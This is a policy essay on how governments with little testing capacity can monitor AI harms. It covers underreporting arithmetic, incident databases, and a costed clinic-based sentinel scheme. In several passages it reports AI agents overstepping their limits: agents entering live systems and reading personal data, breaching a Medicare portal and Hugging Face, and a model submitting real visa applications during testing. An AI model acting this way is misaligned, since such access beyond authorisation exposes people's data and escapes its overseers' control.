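A government that can't examine a model can still find out what happens to the people who use it. One view is that countries with little testing capacity should build this ability first and leave evaluations for later. This is appealing in practice because a nurse can notice a wrong dose without anyone's permission. Complaints can also reveal unexpected failures. Orembo reports that a UN scientific panel found machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides, an error few evaluators would have thought to test for.

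In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) urges African governments to invest in national monitoring, but doesn't argue that it should come before testing. One objection to putting monitoring first is that someone has to get hurt before anyone learns anything. Another is that most harm is probably never reported.

### From a wrong dose to a database

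Suppose over a year the Kiswahili health chatbot gives 1,000 people a wrong dose that makes them ill. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The table adapts these filters to the chatbot, with invented numbers.

| Step | How cases get lost | Cases left |
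|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | The patient recovers, or blames the malaria | 300 |
| They connect it with AI | The nurse assumes the patient misread the packet | 90 |
| They report it | The nurse has forty people waiting and no form | 18 |
| Someone records it | The report doesn't name the product, so a clerk discards it | 9 |
| Someone who can act reads it | The official who could suspend the chatbot never opens the file | 3 |

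The losses at each step multiply, so doubling the share of cases that gets through any one step doubles the number detected at the end. A ministry can start with whichever step is cheapest to improve. Here that might be the second step, since a clinic could simply ask patients whether they had taken advice from a phone.

Real cases are missed in similar ways. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI agents from several developers had entered live systems at Indian organisations during testing and read personal data. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) relays the agency's statement that these organisations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own". CERT-In learned of the access from the developers' voluntary disclosures and its own searches.

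People may also notice harm without knowing that AI was involved. In April 2024, Brazilian police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a personal trainer, from a football stadium and searched him roughly. According to The Brasilians, they checked his documents and only then told him that a facial recognition system had mistaken him for a fugitive. Bastos complained on social media, the story spread, and the state government suspended police use of the technology. If the officers hadn't told him about the system, he could still have complained about the police but would have had no reason to mention AI.

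### What the two main databases collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit cases, mostly as news articles. Human editors decide which ones describe an incident. In the first half of 2026 it listed 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, so the database partly reflects their reading habits.

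AIID accepts reports in 133 languages, including Swahili, and translates them by machine. When it introduced this feature in 2022, its website was available only in English and Spanish. McGregor and Varela (2022) explained in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that they did not trust machine translation in the languages it handled worst, and that they had collaborators who could correct the English and Spanish.

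The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds cases automatically. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models pick out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). An older OECD description, *Event Registry data*, specifies that the 150,000 articles are in English. AIM will probably never pick up a story that appears only on a Kiswahili radio station.

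The public can't yet submit cases to AIM, but the OECD is developing a form for this. The form will follow the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries adapt them to their own laws. A common format would help officials in Kenya and Brazil compare cases. But a nurse won't fill in 29 fields between patients, so she should get a form with about five, and an official can add the rest.

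AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted, but the number of entries is a poor measure of harm. AIM adds articles to an event's entry for only four days, so later coverage may create another entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot was linked to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Conversely, a single entry, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), covers AI-linked cybercrime across the whole continent, with losses of $484 million.

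Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but Iradukunda calculates that it accounted for an average of only about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. If those shares hold for the totals above, AIM has about 120 African incidents and AIID about 60. Most of the recorded African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are comparatively easy to see.

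The other figures are similarly lopsided. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database. It also found that most incidents in AIID involved systems from American companies and that the database's main sources were American and European newspapers.

One African case that the AI Incident Database does include is the South African draft AI policy with fabricated references, which is listed on the database's *Government of South Africa* page. Anyone with an internet connection could check those references, but a trader in Malawi who is wrongly refused a loan because of a credit-scoring model may never learn that the model exists.

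### Local trackers

Local researchers can look for cases that international databases miss. In Brazil, CESeC, a public security research centre, collected 24 cases of alleged facial recognition failures between 2019 and April 2025. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports that a CESeC project identified 509 arrests made with the technology between 2019 and 2022. Its coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said the true number was much larger.

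The 24 failures are almost certainly a small fraction too. The Brasilians cites a report by CESeC and Brazil's federal public defenders which found that more than half of police stops using facial recognition resulted in mistaken identifications. The article doesn't give the number of stops, so the sample may be small. But if that rate held generally, and all 509 arrests were of the right person, police would have stopped more than 500 others by mistake. According to Nunes in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, Brazil had 442 facial recognition projects, which could watch 87 million people.

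Universidad de los Andes in Colombia (2025) has documented more than 1,000 public-sector AI systems in 27 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Its register doesn't record what went wrong, but it shows monitors where to look. If a welfare agency uses an algorithm that nobody has complained about, a legal-aid office could start asking its clients about it.

In India, a tracker on a personal website lists 282 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Its summary, *Key Findings*, describes mainly deepfakes, cloned voices and fraudsters posing as police on video calls. Haryana and the Delhi area together have the most incidents, with 25, and *Key Findings* says that incidents are concentrated in well-connected states partly because reporting is better there. It suggests that the real number could be ten times higher, because people are ashamed to report sexual deepfakes and elderly fraud victims expect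 no help. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the reasons given for underreporting are plausible.

India's government also plans a national database of safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches, New Kerala reports. *AI Incident Reporting*, from CeRAI, a centre at IIT Madras, proposes a framework for one. Africa seems to have no public tracker yet. Iradukunda calls monitoring there severely underdeveloped and asks local journalists and researchers to send cases to the AI Incident Database (AIID) in the meantime.

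### Why few reports do not show safety

The number of reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how many of those cases are reported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Still, they show how a system can become safer per use while harming more people.

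They also show how little reaches a database. After removal of duplicates, AIM had only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Those were deaths and injuries, and most bad conversations presumably lead to neither, but nobody could have estimated the millions of bad conversations from these four cases.

When people do monitor a system and find no harm, the rule of thumb for a clean set of test answers, three divided by the number checked, applies here too. It comes from a short calculation. If a fraction *p* of uses causes harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

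(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If clinic staff followed up 3,000 patients who had asked the chatbot about a dose, and none had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.1%. At 10,000 such conversations a month, about ten people would come to harm each month.

This assumes that staff would notice every case. If they notice only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*), which doubles to 0.2% when they notice half the cases and rises to about 1.7% when they notice 6%. If nobody is watching, *n* is zero and the record is compatible with any rate. A minister who says that the country has had no AI incidents should therefore be asked how many uses somebody checked.

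### What drug safety learned

Medicines regulators have relied on doctors to report suspected side effects since the 1960s, and WHO has pooled reports from different countries since 1968. Even in rich countries, most cases go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with what researchers found by looking, and the median study put under-reporting at 94%. (This is where the 6% above comes from.)

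Poor countries report far fewer adverse drug reactions per person. *Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade* (Aagaard et al., 2012) found that low-income countries sent between 0 and 21 reports per million people a year, while high-income countries sent between 3 and 613. By September 2015, 35 African countries had joined WHO's programme, but they had supplied only 0.88% of its reports, according to *Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* (Ampadu et al., 2016). That is close to Africa's share of AIM. Nobody takes the low figure as evidence that medicines are safer in Africa, and it suggests that giving a country a form and a place to send it achieves little by itself.

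In **sentinel surveillance**, health officials choose a few sites and pay for good records there, instead of relying on reports from everywhere. Many African countries tracked HIV this way from the late 1980s. Staff at selected antenatal clinics tested blood left over from pregnant women's other tests. Nobody had to remember to report cases, and because officials knew how many women had been tested, they could calculate the infection rate and see whether it was rising.

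The sites weren't typical of the country, though. Later household surveys tended to find lower rates of HIV in the general population than the clinic data had suggested. Sentinel sites are more useful for tracking trends than for estimating national totals.

### A sentinel scheme for AI

Kenya could try the same with four clinics, two legal-aid offices and two consumer groups. Each site would ask everyone who comes in a standard question and count the answers, including those from people with nothing to report:

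- **Clinics** would ask whether the patient had followed advice from a chatbot, and a nurse would check the advice of those who had.
- **Legal-aid offices** would ask whether a computer might have played a part in a refused benefit, a lost job or an arrest. Lawyers can then request the records, which a patient usually can't.
- **Consumer groups** would ask about loans, mobile-money fraud and fake voices, and could message a suspect service themselves to see whether it repeats the mistake.

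Each case would need the product's name, the date, what happened and, if possible, a screenshot. One coordinator would collect the cases every week, remove duplicates and call the regulator about anything urgent. A regional hub could pool them with cases from Tanzania and Uganda.

Suppose 100,000 Kenyans a year ask the chatbot about a dose, and 0.5% of them are harmed. A national form that captures 1% of those 500 cases would produce five reports, and the regulator couldn't tell whether that was many or few. If the four clinics each see 1,000 patients a month and 5% of those have asked the chatbot about a dose, the nurses would meet 2,400 users a year. About 12 of them would have been harmed, and nurses who notice 60% of cases would find seven. The regulator would get two more cases than from the national form, and would also know that they came from 2,400 users.

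The rate of harm at the clinics would probably be higher than among all users, because people who are harmed are more likely to visit a clinic. The clinic data would also leave out those who die at home. The regulator should therefore watch for changes, such as a jump from two cases a quarter to eight after the company switches models, and not treat the clinic rate as the national one.

The scheme would also miss rare harms. If only one user in 10,000 were harmed, the nurses would have about a 13% chance of finding even one case in a year. A national hotline is still worth having for such cases, as long as nobody takes a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

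Asking the question takes about fifteen seconds per patient, and following up 50 users at fifteen minutes each takes twelve or thirteen hours a month. Together, these take about four hours a week at each clinic. If all eight sites needed five hours a week at $10 an hour, staff time would cost about $20,000 a year, and a coordinator might cost another $30,000. The total of about $50,000 is less than half the cost of the four-person testing team in the earlier budget.

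Sentinel sites could also follow the same people over time, which news-based databases can't do. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drawn from three public databases. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or litigant, and slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produced an event that anyone could report. A school or youth clinic that questioned the same children every term might detect some of these harms.

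### When the people affected cannot know

Clinics and legal-aid offices can't record a harm that their clients have no way of noticing. In the Buenos Aires facial recognition case, for example, a person whose face the police had looked up without legal grounds would have noticed nothing and had nothing to report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how the searches on more than 15,000 people outside the fugitive list came to light in 2022 only because two civil-society groups, ODIA and CELS, had sued. A regulator could look for this kind of misuse much sooner by requiring the police to keep search logs and comparing a random sample of the searches with the fugitive list every month.

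Sometimes only the developer knows that harm has occurred. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia waited about three months even though it is rich and belongs to the Network. A country with less influence over OpenAI could hardly count on hearing sooner.

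### Do American reports reach other governments?

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws do little for a regulator in Nairobi, because they apply only to a few frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require the reports to be published, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as Ireri and colleagues note. Harm from wrong malaria doses given by a Kenyan company's chatbot would fall far below that threshold.

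Even serious events can fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require that reports to different authorities be combined or published.

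When California receives a report, its law lets officials share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the state must produce a yearly anonymised summary, from which other countries could learn about types of failure, but it would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

The federal government has also started to ask for reports. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and appointed an official to design the process. That process is for informing American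 officials, so Kenya would still depend on the developer or the US government to pass the news on.

A government can do more with companies that operate on its territory. India's telecoms regulator has proposed making operators answerable for the AI they use, including AI bought from vendors, and requiring them to report serious failures, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Kenya could put a similar duty on the company behind the chatbot and require it to forward any warning from its American developer within a day. The Network could agree that a member who learns of an incident like the Medicare breach must tell the affected country, even if that country is not a member. Iradukunda also suggests using the Network to share incident information.

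### What reports cannot catch in time

Reports work best when a harm is frequent, visible and reversible. If the chatbot wrongly tells ten people to take a tablet with food, the regulator can correct the advice before the next thousand ask. But if it tells a woman with heavy bleeding to wait at home, the first report may be of her death. The regulator should test questions like hers before launch, however good its clinics are at noticing harm.

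Misuse by armed groups is even harder to catch this way, because nobody involved wants to report it. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, an armed group in West and Central Africa, used several widely available models to plan attacks and design weapons. The findings can help developers and other governments fix weak safeguards, but the group was already using the models extensively. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first incident might itself be a catastrophe, so countries need test results before the model is released, even if somebody else runs the tests.

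Reports also go out of date. A clinic may need three months to collect enough cases to show that a chatbot is dangerous, and by then the company may have changed the model. The old cases are still useful because the regulator can turn each one into a test question and try it on the new version the same day. A ministry with $50,000 a year and no testing team could reasonably start with the sentinel sites, run a short dosing test before each launch, and use incoming cases to choose what to test next.
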